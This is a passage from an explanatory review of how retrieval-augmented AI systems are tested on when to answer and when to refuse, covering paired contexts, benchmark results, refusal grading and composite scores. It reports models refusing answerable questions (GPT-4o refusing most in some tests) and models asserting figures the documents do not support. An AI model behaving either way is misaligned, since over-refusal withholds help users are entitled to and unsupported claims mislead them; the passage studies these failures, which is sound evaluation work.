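|---|---|---|
| **Answers from the answerable context** | Right both times | Always answers |
| **Refuses the answerable context** | Always refuses | Wrong both times |

Zhang and colleagues define two joint accuracies over such pairs:

- **Decision accuracy** = share of questions for which the model answers from the answerable context and refuses the unanswerable one
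- **Strict accuracy** = share of questions for which it also gives the correct answer from the answerable context

A model that answers "nine years" when given the product sheet and refuses when it isn't gets credit for choosing when to answer and when to refuse, but it gets no credit under the strict measure.

It is hard to get high joint accuracy without reading the context. A model that always answers or always refuses scores 0. One that chooses at random whether to answer, with equal odds, gets both decisions right for 25% of questions. A plain average of the two accuracies would give all three strategies 50%, as it did for the lazy judges of refusals.

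### Why separate rates do not determine the joint one

Suppose a model answers from 80 of 100 answerable contexts and refuses 80 of the 100 matching unanswerable ones. It has made 20 false refusals and 20 false acceptances. It was right both times on 60 questions if these errors fall on 40 different questions, and on 80 if they fall on the same 20. Two rates of 0.80 can therefore produce a decision accuracy anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, with 0.64 expected if the errors are independent.

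In general, if r is the false refusal rate, f the false acceptance rate and w the share of questions on which the model is wrong both times, then

decision accuracy = 1 − r − f + w

We need w because r and f both count those questions. It must be between zero and the smaller of the two error rates, which gives the same limits as for a judge's paired verdicts on refusals.

The model with a joint score of 0.60 always answers 20 of the questions and always refuses another 20, whatever the context contains. The model with a joint score of 0.80 refuses 20 questions when the evidence is present and answers the same 20 when it is missing. The second model's behavior is stranger, and few people would expect it, but only paired data can rule it out.

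PFaithBench's averages do rule it out for most models. The table shows six of them, with the share each got wrong both times, calculated from the formula.

| Model | False acceptance rate | False refusal rate | Decision accuracy | Wrong both times | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% | 0.3% | 57.6% |
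| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 66.8% | 1.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.8% | 39.1% | 23.3% | 11.2% | 5.8% |

Only Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, was wrong both times on more than 4% of questions. Olmo-3.1-32B is the most informative case because its two error rates are nearly equal, so its decision accuracy could have been anywhere from 65% to 82%, and it was close to 65%. When these models fail, they nearly always do the same thing with both contexts. On this benchmark, subtracting the two error rates from 100% therefore gives a good estimate of decision accuracy for all but the weakest models, but only the paired results could show this.

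### Most models answer too readily

Zhang and colleagues report 39 sets of results for 27 models, all with downloadable weights. Twelve of the models were tested both with and without an extended reasoning mode. The researchers count 35 sets in which the model answered too readily much more often than it refused too readily, but the averages in their table give 34. The five exceptions are Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning and, by less than two percentage points each, Phi-3-mini and Olmo-3.1-32B.

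Mislabelled contexts probably do not explain the pattern. False acceptances were most common on questions that need several passages, where removing one passage does not always make the question unanswerable. But on single-passage questions, where two people checked every unanswerable context, 35 of the 39 models still leaned towards answering.

Models may be more likely to answer an unanswerable question when the context contains partial evidence. In 37 of the 39 cases, the false acceptance rate was higher on multi-passage questions than on single-passage ones. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode answered from 79% of the unanswerable multi-passage contexts and 54% of the unanswerable single-passage ones. A model with one of two necessary facts has more to build an answer from than a model whose only passage has lost its key sentence. Wrong labels could also account for some of the gap.

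The results also show that testing with only one kind of context would be misleading. Qwen3.6-27B with extended reasoning gave the most correct answers from answerable contexts (81.4%), and Olmo-3-7B refused unanswerable ones most often (87.8%). Each would have ranked first on a benchmark with only that kind of context, but their strict accuracies were about 34% and 32%, roughly half that of the best model.

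The gap between decision accuracy and strict accuracy shows how often a model switches correctly between answering and refusing but gets the answer wrong. It was widest for the counterfactual contexts, which contradict known facts. On these, Gemma-4-31B had a decision accuracy of 69.7% and a strict accuracy of 34.8%, compared with 75.7% and 70.7% on the true versions of the same contexts. In many of these cases, the model presumably gave the answer it remembered instead of the one in the passage.

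PFaithBench includes no models that companies offer only as a paid service. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models from 2025 on 54 questions about invented companies and people, which a model cannot answer from memory. The models received each question twice, once with at least eight passages that included the supporting ones, and once with the supporting ones removed. The researchers report the two error rates but no joint accuracy. Because some of the error rates are low, the limits derived above give a fairly narrow range for joint accuracy.

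On the English questions, GPT-5 made 5 false refusals and at most 4 false acceptances, so it made both decisions correctly for 45 to 49 of the 54 questions, or 83–91%. Claude Sonnet 4 made at most 2 false acceptances but 20 false refusals, so it made both decisions correctly for only 59–63%. It had the best abstention score of all 15 models but also the highest false refusal rate. On the Japanese originals of the same questions, it made only 8 false refusals, so how often it refused wrongly depended heavily on the language.

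The errors that Itai and colleagues describe suggest that models can falsely refuse when the evidence is hard to piece together. When the researchers split a large table into chunks and shuffled them, many models refused even though all the data was there. A bank that stores long fee tables in pieces could see similar refusals, and changing the model might not help.

### Thinking longer usually means answering more

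Twelve PFaithBench models can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they generate a long chain of reasoning before replying. Thinking raised the false acceptance rate in ten of them, usually by more than 20 percentage points, even though it gives the model more room to check whether the evidence is there.

| Model | False acceptance, without → with thinking | False refusal, without → with thinking | Strict accuracy, without → with thinking |
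|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% → 41.2% | 26.6% → 6.2% | 50.6% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8% → 56.4% | 8.1% → 4.0% | 51.7% → 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 43.3% → 42.3% | 5.8% → 5.9% | 38.3% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% → 17.3% | 5.6% → 8.6% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% → 53.5% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 53.8% → 34.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% → 56.6% | 6.4% → 2.1% | 55.2% → 33.8% |

False refusals fell in the same ten cases, so thinking mostly made the models answer more often. The drop in false refusals rarely made up for the rise in false acceptances. With thinking, Qwen3-8B made about 20 fewer false refusals per 100 questions but about 23 more false acceptances.

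Qwen3.5-9B is the clear exception, as thinking nearly halved its false acceptance rate and gave it the best strict accuracy of any model tested. The 15-point change is far too large to be chance in a benchmark of 3,344 pairs. Size does not explain it either, because both smaller and larger models from the same family changed in the opposite direction. The other exception, Qwen3.5-2B, barely changed.

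Zhang and colleagues suggest that training causes the general bias. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. A justified "I don't know" gets no reward, so this training encourages models to attempt an answer. The explanation is plausible, but we would need more detail about how Qwen3.5-9B was trained to explain why the same approach did not produce the same result.

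Every model receives the benchmark's instruction to reason step by step, including those with thinking switched off. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the trained thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning, rather than the effect of reasoning versus no reasoning.

Other studies disagree about how reasoning affects refusal. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason worsened abstention by 24% on average. Muhamed and colleagues found that letting Claude-4-Sonnet think for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. In LIT-RAGBench, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B refused slightly more often than the ordinary version, both when it should have and when it shouldn't. A designer therefore has to test the exact model and mode that the service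 will use.

### Refusing for the right reason

RefusalBench sets a harder task, in which the model must either answer or return a code for what is wrong with the context. A refusal counts as correct only if the code is correct. Claude-4-Sonnet had the best score on the single-document test, 73.0%. With ten passages per context, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

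A model that correctly refuses to answer still scores nothing if it gives the wrong reason, such as saying information is missing when two current product sheets contradict each other. These figures therefore do not mean that the models answered more than half of the questions they should have refused. The models defaulted to "missing information", which made up a quarter of all their outputs on the single-document test. For a bank, giving the wrong reason is a smaller problem than giving an unsupported figure, but it could send the customer to look for a document that doesn't exist.

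On the single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals but named the right category of reason just 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those are the low-intensity items, so the rate probably overstates how often GPT-4o would refuse on unedited passages. It had answered the unedited versions correctly, so either the complications or the list of refusal codes in the prompt caused these refusals.

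Muhamed and colleagues found that models with fewer false refusals tended to have more missed refusals, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates across models. They describe this as a trade-off that models are forced into, but the correlation does not rule out a model improving on both. Claude-4-Sonnet did comparatively well at deciding when to refuse and at saying why.

*HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models that search for information over several steps, and sorts their refusals into four kinds: those that give the intended reason, those that give a wrong reason, those that give no specific reason, and those that result from failing at an earlier, solvable step. Suppose a customer asks for the fee on the bank's longest loan, and the documents identify the loan but not the fee. The model should refuse because the fee is missing. If it refuses because it could not work out which loan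 is longest, the refusal would still look like a success in most benchmarks.

### Results for newer models

The newest models in RefusalBench date from the first half of 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun on later ones. The most recent figures for leading models come from *SAGE-QA* (November 2026), which used 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. The Claude model it tested answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, and the Gemini model answered 11.3%. Open-weight models without special training answered between 29% and 51%.

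This suggests the leading closed models are now much better at refusing than most open ones, at least when a single passage lacks the answer. But SQuAD 2.0 has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen it in training. Its answerable and unanswerable questions are not matched, so the test cannot give a joint accuracy. It may also be easier than a set of ten hard negatives.

Overall accuracy is still a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from some multiple-choice questions about long texts. Two recent Gemini models differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy on the ordinary questions, but by 42 points in how often they picked an answer when none was right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that commercial RAG products also differed more in how they abstained than in how accurate they were when they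 answered.

### What an instruction to refuse changes

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) measured the effect of the instruction on three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each question came with several versions of a five-passage context. In the supportive version, every passage contained the evidence. In the missing version, all five were hard negatives. In the misleading version, one passage had a false answer in place of the true one, and the other four were hard negatives.

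The simplest instruction was to answer using only the context. A second added that the model should abstain if the context did not contain enough information. A third was to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding. Setiawan also tried two checks that use the answer the model gives from memory, without any passages. The first makes the model refuse if that answer differs from the one it gives with the passages. The second makes it refuse if another program finds that a passage contradicts the remembered answer. The table gives the share of questions that the models answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets.

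| Method | Evidence missing | Evidence misleading | Evidence supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context only | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Plus a rule to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Plus reasoning about sufficiency | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Plus comparison with the remembered answer | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Plus a check for contradicting passages | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

When the evidence was missing, the rule to abstain removed nearly all the remaining false acceptances. Most of these came from Phi-4-mini on one dataset, where its false acceptance rate fell from 26.7% to 1.0%. The other models' rates were already low.

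The rule also led models to answer 12 percentage points fewer questions even when the evidence was supportive. Of the 378 answers they dropped, 54% had been wrong and 46% correct. About 43% of all answers had been wrong before the rule, so the models were only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to drop.

Missing evidence looks surprisingly easy here. Llama-3.1-8B almost never answered without evidence once it had the rule to abstain, while in PFaithBench it answered from 49% of the unanswerable contexts, although that benchmark's instruction also tells models not to guess. There are at least two likely reasons:

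- The contexts differ. Setiawan replaced every supporting passage, while PFaithBench removes a single fact or passage and keeps everything around it. A context with most of the right details is harder to refuse.
- The output format differs. Setiawan required every response to begin with a field marked either "answer" or "abstain", even under the simplest instruction. This reminds the model on every question that refusing is possible.

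*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* offers some evidence for the second reason. When the researchers added a printed "none" option to the same questions, all eleven models gave fewer false answers, but ten of them also rejected more questions that did have a correct answer. The paper concludes that any abstention rate has to be reported with the format that produced it. The test was multiple choice, but the advice seems sensible for RAG too, because a false acceptance rate is very hard to interpret without the wording of the instruction and the required output format.

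### When the passage supports a wrong answer

Models answered far more often when the context was misleading than when it was missing, in every combination of model, dataset and method. Even with the rule to abstain, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74% of the questions with misleading contexts from one dataset. About 60% of answers to questions with misleading contexts repeated the planted falsehood, and only 4% were correct. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports that its test of a similar instruction agrees with these findings.

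Whether these answers are errors depends on how each test defines an error. Suppose someone changes the product sheet to "at most nine years" and no other passage mentions the term. Under Setiawan's rule, the model should refuse, and even "seven years" counts as a failure because the test measures whether the model detects an unreliable context. In PFaithBench's counterfactual contexts, the equivalent of "nine years" is the only correct answer. Joren and colleagues would also call the altered sheet sufficient.

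Under the instruction, the model should refuse if the context lacks enough information, but the altered sheet contains enough, and nothing in the other four passages conflicts with it. The model could detect the change only from an awkward substitution or from memory, which the instruction forbids it to use. Memory would not have helped much, since the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages. The high answer rates are therefore good evidence that an instruction to refuse cannot protect a bank from an incorrect document, but weak evidence that the models disregard such an instruction.

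The two memory checks reduce the problem, but with a drawback few services would accept. Comparing the answer with the remembered one cut the answer rate on misleading contexts to 13.3%, but the models then refused to answer from half the supportive contexts they could have used to answer correctly. These refusals are to be expected, because organisations use RAG for facts that models don't know. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not solutions.

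These results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models might do better, but one small study suggests that they can also be misled. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 74 questions it had answered correctly from memory. GPT-4o got 57% of them wrong when given three misleading passages and 38% wrong when given three passages from ordinary Wikipedia pages, so the false content accounts for only part of the errors. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted, but nothing about refusing.

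### Good judges can be poor writers

A judging test is easier to score than an answering test, because its labels are known in advance and no one has to grade free text. K-FinHallu helps show whether a judging test could replace an answering test, because Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash both as judges and as writers on the same material. In the writing test, each model replied to the 404 questions whose original pairings were correct. Based on the earlier reconstruction of the test set, about 352 of these had answerable contexts and 52 had unanswerable ones. The judging figures below come from the two-way test.

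| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals it flagged as a judge | 47 of 52 (90%) | 46 of 52 (88%) |
| False refusals it wrote itself | 186 of about 352 (53%) | 3 of about 352 (1%) |
| False acceptances it flagged as a judge | 39 of 39 (100%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |
| False acceptances it wrote itself | 14 of about 52 (27%) | 44 of about 52 (85%) |

The two models performed almost identically when judging false refusals, but when they wrote their own responses, one refused more than half of the answerable questions and the other refused almost none. Gemini rejected about three-quarters of the unsupported answers it was shown, but it gave its own answer in 44 of about 52 cases where the context did not support one.

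Predictions also depend on which judging test is used, which makes them even less reliable. In the four-way test, GPT-4o gave the right label to fewer than 10% of the false refusals, so a reader who saw only that result might guess, correctly, that it refuses too much. The 90% from the two-way test would suggest the opposite. Neither guess would be well founded, because EXAONE-4.0-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also did badly on false refusals in the four-way test, and nobody has measured how they write on this material.

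A likely explanation is that the two tasks set different thresholds. A judge only has to check a given answer or refusal against the passages, while a model writing its own response has to decide how much evidence is enough to answer, and its training and instructions strongly affect that decision. Gemini may well have been able to detect that the evidence was missing but answered anyway. If so, asking the model to judge its own draft could catch some false acceptances, though Cho and colleagues did not try this.

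The writing figures may be unreliable for several reasons. Cho and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, so a reply such as "The documents do not mention fees, but the maximum term is seven years" could count as a refusal. If GPT-4o often adds such remarks, its count of 186 false refusals is too high. Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded the remaining replies. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their output vary, but judged at 0. The test also included few unanswerable contexts.

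Results from other benchmarks support the GPT-4o finding more than the Gemini one. GPT-4o also refused most of the answerable questions in RefusalBench, where another language model graded the replies. But Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly refused 46 of the 60 Japanese questions in LIT-RAGBench that called for a refusal, and 53 of the 60 English ones. Its 85% false acceptance rate in K-FinHallu must be due in good part to that test's hard negatives, instructions or grading method. Even so, keyword matching and a change of temperature are unlikely to explain why two models that judged refusals equally well made 186 and 3 false refusals when they wrote their own responses.

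A bank should therefore choose its chatbot by an answering test and use a judging test only for a model that will screen replies.

### False acceptances and false refusals in use

Cho and colleagues compared their benchmark with 224 hallucinations from a working financial chatbot, including 65 false acceptances and 11 false refusals. These came from a review of 2,265 responses. Human assessors flagged 960 responses as faulty, and experts then inspected 434 of those closely.

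The chatbot made about six false acceptances for every false refusal. Most PFaithBench models also erred towards answering, but GPT-4o did not. If the 434 inspected cases are typical of all 960, false acceptances made up about 6% of all responses and false refusals about 1%. The error rates used above can't be calculated for the chatbot because the researchers do not report how many contexts were answerable. If the retriever usually found the right passage, even a modest number of false acceptances could mean that the chatbot answered most of the time when the passage was missing.

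The count of false refusals may also be too low. Assessors can flag an unsupported figure when they don't find it in the passages, but they have to find the answer there to know that a refusal was wrong. People reviewing hundreds of responses could easily accept "The documents do not say" without checking.

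## Grading written responses and computing scores

Graders of an answering test first have to separate refusals from answers. The two basic error rates depend only on this decision, so any mistake in it directly affects both.

### Recognising a refusal

The cheapest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "do not mention" or "cannot find", as Cho and colleagues did for replies from GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Anyone can repeat a keyword search exactly, but it can confuse answers with refusals. "The documents do not give the maximum, but it is usually seven years" contains a refusal phrase and an unsupported figure. If the product sheet is missing, the search will record this false acceptance as a true refusal. "Your branch can tell you how long you can borrow for" gives no figure and contains none of the usual phrases, so the search will record it as an answer.

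*From Evidence to Judgment* requires models to write "CANNOT ANSWER, INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE" when the documents fall short, so a program can score the decision without a grader interpreting the wording. But a model may still refuse in its own words. If the program accepts only the exact string, "I can't find this in the documents" counts as an answer, and a comparison between a model trained to write the string and an untrained one partly measures how well each follows the format. Replies that break off early cause a similar problem, so the researchers rerun the same prompt with a higher length limit when a reply does not fit the format.

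A language model can grade refusals however they are worded, but the designer has to choose the labels. Zhang and colleagues label replies as "don't know", correct or wrong. Peng and colleagues label them as answered, unanswered or asking for clarification, and separately as acceptable or unacceptable. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on the request. If a user asks "Is a pet allowed?" without naming a place, the system may refuse, ask which place the user means, or cover several possibilities. If a user asks a text-only system for a photo, the system has to say it can't provide one.

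Three of the authors labelled 150 replies by hand. They agreed at a rate of 0.76 on the first set of labels and 0.83 on the second, although the paper calls the first measure objective and the second subjective. Agreement may be higher on the second set because it has only two labels instead of three.

Grading errors matter most when the real rate is low. Let R be the share of replies that really are refusals, s the share of refusals that the grader recognises, and e the share of answers that it mistakes for refusals. Then

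measured refusal rate = R × s + (1 − R) × e

Suppose a grader recognises 90% of refusals and mistakes 5% of answers for refusals. If a model refuses 2% of answerable questions, its measured false refusal rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the real rate. If it refuses half of them, the measured rate will be 47.5%, close to the real 50%. A designer can estimate the grader's two rates from a hand-labelled sample and use them to calculate the real refusal rate, but should do so separately for answerable and unanswerable contexts, because models probably add more caveats when evidence is missing.

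None of these labels fits the reply "The maximum term is seven years with branch approval" when the passages don't mention approval. A grader would probably mark it correct because it matches the reference answer.

### Grading each part of a reply

*When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study Vahid Mohammadi published in November 2026, has a separate verdict for such replies. It also grades each part of a question individually, because real documents often cover only some parts.

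The pilot has five scenarios from UK immigration, international education and software tools. In each, a user asks a three-part question, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is enough. Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference material for each scenario. Three cover one part each, two cover two parts each, and one covers all three. This gives 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

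Some versions can lead a model to a conclusion that the material doesn't support. In one, the material says that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but it doesn't say what the surcharge pays for. A model may then conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

A grader gives each part one of six verdicts. In the examples below, a bank customer asks for the maximum term and the early repayment fee, and the documents give only the term.

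| Verdict | Does the material cover the part? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | "The maximum term is seven years." |
| Answer plus claim | Yes | "The maximum term is seven years, and most customers choose five." |
| Unnecessary withholding | Yes | "I have no information about the term." |
| Correct withholding | No | "I have no information about the fee." |
| Unsupported claim | No | "The fee is usually 1%." |
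| Refusal | Either | The model declines on grounds of safety or policy. |

Under the grading rules, a response that says nothing about a part of the question that the context doesn't cover is counted as correctly withholding an answer on that part. A claim still counts if it is hedged, so "I don't know, but it is usually 1%" is an unsupported claim. Added claims count against the model even if they are true, as do claims that are stronger than the context, such as when "may" becomes "will". Advice and close paraphrases don't count as claims.

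Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, with five replies per case. In the first run, the models received only the material and a sentence giving them the role of an advisory assistant. The second run added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when it did not cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded all the replies. The percentages exclude parts of questions that a model declined to answer on safety or policy grounds.

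| | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, as a share of uncovered parts | 71% → 0% | 90% → 6% |
| Added claims, as a share of covered parts | 25% → 2% | 26% → 8% |
| Unnecessary withholding, as a share of covered parts | 0% → 0% | 1% → 7% |

The first figure in each pair therefore reflects how the models behave without instructions on how to use the material, not an inability to hold back. The instruction led Llama to withhold 7% of the answers it could have given, but had no such effect on Claude.

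With the instruction, most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and "many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "no". The first error could discourage a student whose programme accepts a 6.0. A grader that only separates answers from refusals would miss both errors.

The pilot is very small. One person wrote the cases, rules and hand labels, and tested two models, one of which also did the grading. The 95% interval for Claude's 71% runs from 55% to 86%. The drop after the instruction is far too large to be due to chance, but each scenario has only about 40 uncovered parts, so the differences between scenarios are only suggestive.

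### Checking the grader

Mohammadi checked the grader by labelling three samples of 30 parts without seeing its verdicts.

| Round | Rules | Parts on which grader and author agreed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No verdict for added claims | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2 | Verdict for added claims introduced | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3, Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader | Boundary rules added | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
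| 3, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as grader | Boundary rules added | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Agreement was high when the grader only had to tell whether the model had answered, but it fell when the grader also had to notice small additions. The high agreement in the first round therefore does not measure how well the grader applies the later rules.

The hand labels were not fully reliable either. Of the twelve disagreements in the second round, five were the author's labeling mistakes, three came from added claims that the grader clearly missed, and four were borderline. The difference of two parts between the graders in the third round is too small to show that Sonnet is better.

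The pilot also tested the RAGAS faithfulness measure, which penalises replies that correctly withhold an answer. The pilot's own grader matched the author's judgement on 19 of 20 replies about whether they contained an unsupported claim. RAGAS matched on only 15, because it flagged every reply, including the five that the author considered clean. No pass mark would have separated those five from the others.

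Replacing the grader changed the results more than any of these checks would suggest. Sonnet graded the same replies again:

| | Claude, graded by Haiku | Llama, graded by Haiku | Claude, graded by Sonnet | Llama, graded by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly, no instruction | 54% | 44% | 30% | 32% |
| Parts handled correctly, with instruction | 99% | 87% | 90% | 81% |
| Added claims, no instruction | 25% | 26% | 56% | 41% |
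| Added claims, with instruction | 2% | 8% | 17% | 19% |

Without the instruction, Claude led Llama by 10 percentage points when Haiku graded the replies, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19 points. When Sonnet graded the same replies, Claude was 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 points behind to 8 ahead.

Sonnet found more added claims than Haiku did in both models' replies, especially Haiku's. Haiku was therefore lenient in general. It may also have favoured its own replies, but the two models write too differently for the pilot to establish this. With Sonnet as the grader, the instruction still reduced unsupported claims from 85% to 2% for Claude and from 93% to 9% for Llama. An effect this large is much safer to report from a single grader than a ten-point gap between models.

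### Larger studies of model graders

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as graders and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The results show which checks can mislead a designer, but not how well the graders recognise refusals, because they mostly chose the better of two replies.

One is the raw agreement rate. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. All 21 graders had a gap of between 33 and 42 points. Kappa is

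κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third for three equally common verdicts. But that much chance agreement would only lower Gemini's kappa to about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw rate leaves out every comparison people called a tie. Agreement figures are therefore comparable only if they cover the same items.

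Repeating the test can also mislead, because a grader can make the same error each time. Qwen3-8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, yet it favoured one position so strongly that the reply shown there won about 69% of the time, instead of the 50% expected when each pair appears in both orders. Position doesn't matter when a grader sees one reply at a time, but the grader can still be consistently wrong about refusals, for example by counting every "please check with the bank" as one.

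Graders still need to give repeatable results, and they do not always do so. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found low agreement between a model's ratings over several runs with the same prompt. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but does not prevent results from changing over time. In early runs of Mohammadi's pilot at that setting, nine out of ten runs of one case agreed, but three more runs six days later all gave the opposite result.

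A grader's record on one task is also weak evidence of how well it will do on another. Llama-3.3-70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders can pick the objectively correct reply. A grader's reliability can also vary within a single benchmark. *From Evidence to Judgment* compared the combined vote of three models on each reply with human reviews. Kappa was 0.78 for whether the documents supported the claims, but 0.41 for whether the reply handled conflicting documents correctly. People agreed with each other at only 0.67 on the second question, so part of the difficulty was in the question itself.

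Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation between graders' errors as a separate part of reliability. It also records how the software handles verdicts it cannot read. If the software silently counts them as answers, the grader's formatting errors will appear as false acceptances by the model.

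The most useful check on the grader in a RAG test is to compare its grades with hand labels and report agreement separately for refusals, hedged answers and answers that add content not in the context. The hand-labelled sample needs enough of each type to measure this agreement. The designer should repeat the check whenever the grading rules or the grader change.

### Combining the results into one score

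Trust-Score, the measure that Song and colleagues propose, includes an F1 score for refusals and another for answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. For refusals,

- precision = unanswerable questions refused ÷ all questions refused
- recall = unanswerable questions refused ÷ all unanswerable questions
- F1(refusal) = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

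For answers,

- precision = answerable questions answered ÷ all questions answered
- recall = answerable questions answered ÷ all answerable questions
- F1(answer) = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The average of the two is called the grounded-refusal score. The two recalls are one minus the false acceptance rate and one minus the false refusal rate. The precisions also depend on how many questions of each kind the test contains.

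The answer F1 does not check whether an answer is correct. If the context includes the product sheet, "nine years" counts as much as "seven years". Trust-Score measures correctness and citations separately, then averages those two scores with the grounded-refusal score.

Models that behave very differently can get similar values for that average. On ASQA, a set of questions that often need long answers, Llama-3-8B answered only 1.5% of the questions when the prompt included two worked examples, and its Trust-Score was 39.36. When it instead wrote answers from memory and a program added citations afterwards, it answered 77.5% and its Trust-Score was 38.10. The first method scored higher overall because its citation score was 86.50, compared with 28.01 for the second. But the citation score covers only the questions a model answers, about 14 out of 948 for the first method.

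Peng and colleagues use a simpler combination in UAEval4RAG:

joint score = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × acceptable ratio

Correctness is the share of answerable questions that the system answers correctly, and the acceptable ratio is the share of unanswerable requests that it handles acceptably. The paper weights correctness at 0.7 (w₁) and the acceptable ratio at 0.3 (w₂), so a one-point gain in correctness raises the score as much as a gain of about 2.3 points in the acceptable ratio. A system with 80% correctness and a 40% acceptable ratio scores 0.68, as does one with 65% correctness and a 75% acceptable ratio, though a bank might strongly prefer one over the other.

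Correctness also combines false refusals with wrong answers. A system that refuses 20% of answerable questions gets the same score as one that answers 20% of them wrongly, though wrong answers are much more dangerous for a customer. The joint score has the advantage of visible weights that do not change with the number of questions of each kind. Peng and colleagues say that no weights suit every system and that users should choose their own.

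### The mix of questions

In the benchmark of *From Evidence to Judgment*, 608 of the 736 questions are answerable, so a model that always answers scores 0.826. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.825 with a 40-word prompt and no special training, but its refusal F1 was 0.015. Together, these two figures imply that it correctly refused one of the 128 unanswerable questions and wrongly refused two answerable ones.

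The refusal F1 reveals this model's weakness, but its average with the answer F1 still depends on the mix. Song and colleagues report results on three datasets with very different mixes. The table shows the grounded-refusal score, out of 100, for two strategies that involve no reading.

| Dataset | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Always answering | Always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
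| ASQA | 610 | 338 | 39.15 | 26.28 |
| QAMPARI | 295 | 705 | 22.78 | 41.35 |
| ELI5 | 207 | 793 | 17.15 | 44.23 |

With worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B refused every question on both ASQA and QAMPARI, yet its grounded-refusal score was 15 points higher on QAMPARI. A plain average of the two recalls would have been 50% on both datasets. A grounded-refusal score is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of these two strategies beside it.

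The mix can also change which model comes first. Suppose model A has a false acceptance rate of 40% and a false refusal rate of 5%, and model B has the reverse. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, f the false acceptance rate and r the false refusal rate, then

error rate = u × f + (1 − u) × r

| Share of unanswerable questions | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Grounded-refusal score, A | Grounded-refusal score, B |
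|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5% | 36.5% | 76.9 | 54.5 |
| 50% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| 60% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 74.0 | 78.7 |

On a balanced test, the two models tie on both measures, although they behave in opposite ways. With no change to either model, A scores far better when few questions are unanswerable, and B does when many are.

Two models that Zhang and colleagues tested come close to this example. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode answers too readily, Olmo-3-7B refuses too readily, and both make the right pair of decisions for 41.7% of the questions. If 10% of a bank's questions were unanswerable and the models' error rates stayed the same as in the tests, Qwen would go wrong on about 8% of all questions and Olmo on about 45%. If 60% were unanswerable, Qwen would go wrong on about 35% and Olmo on about 27%. The better model for the bank therefore depends on how often its searches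 fail.

### When one error costs more than the other

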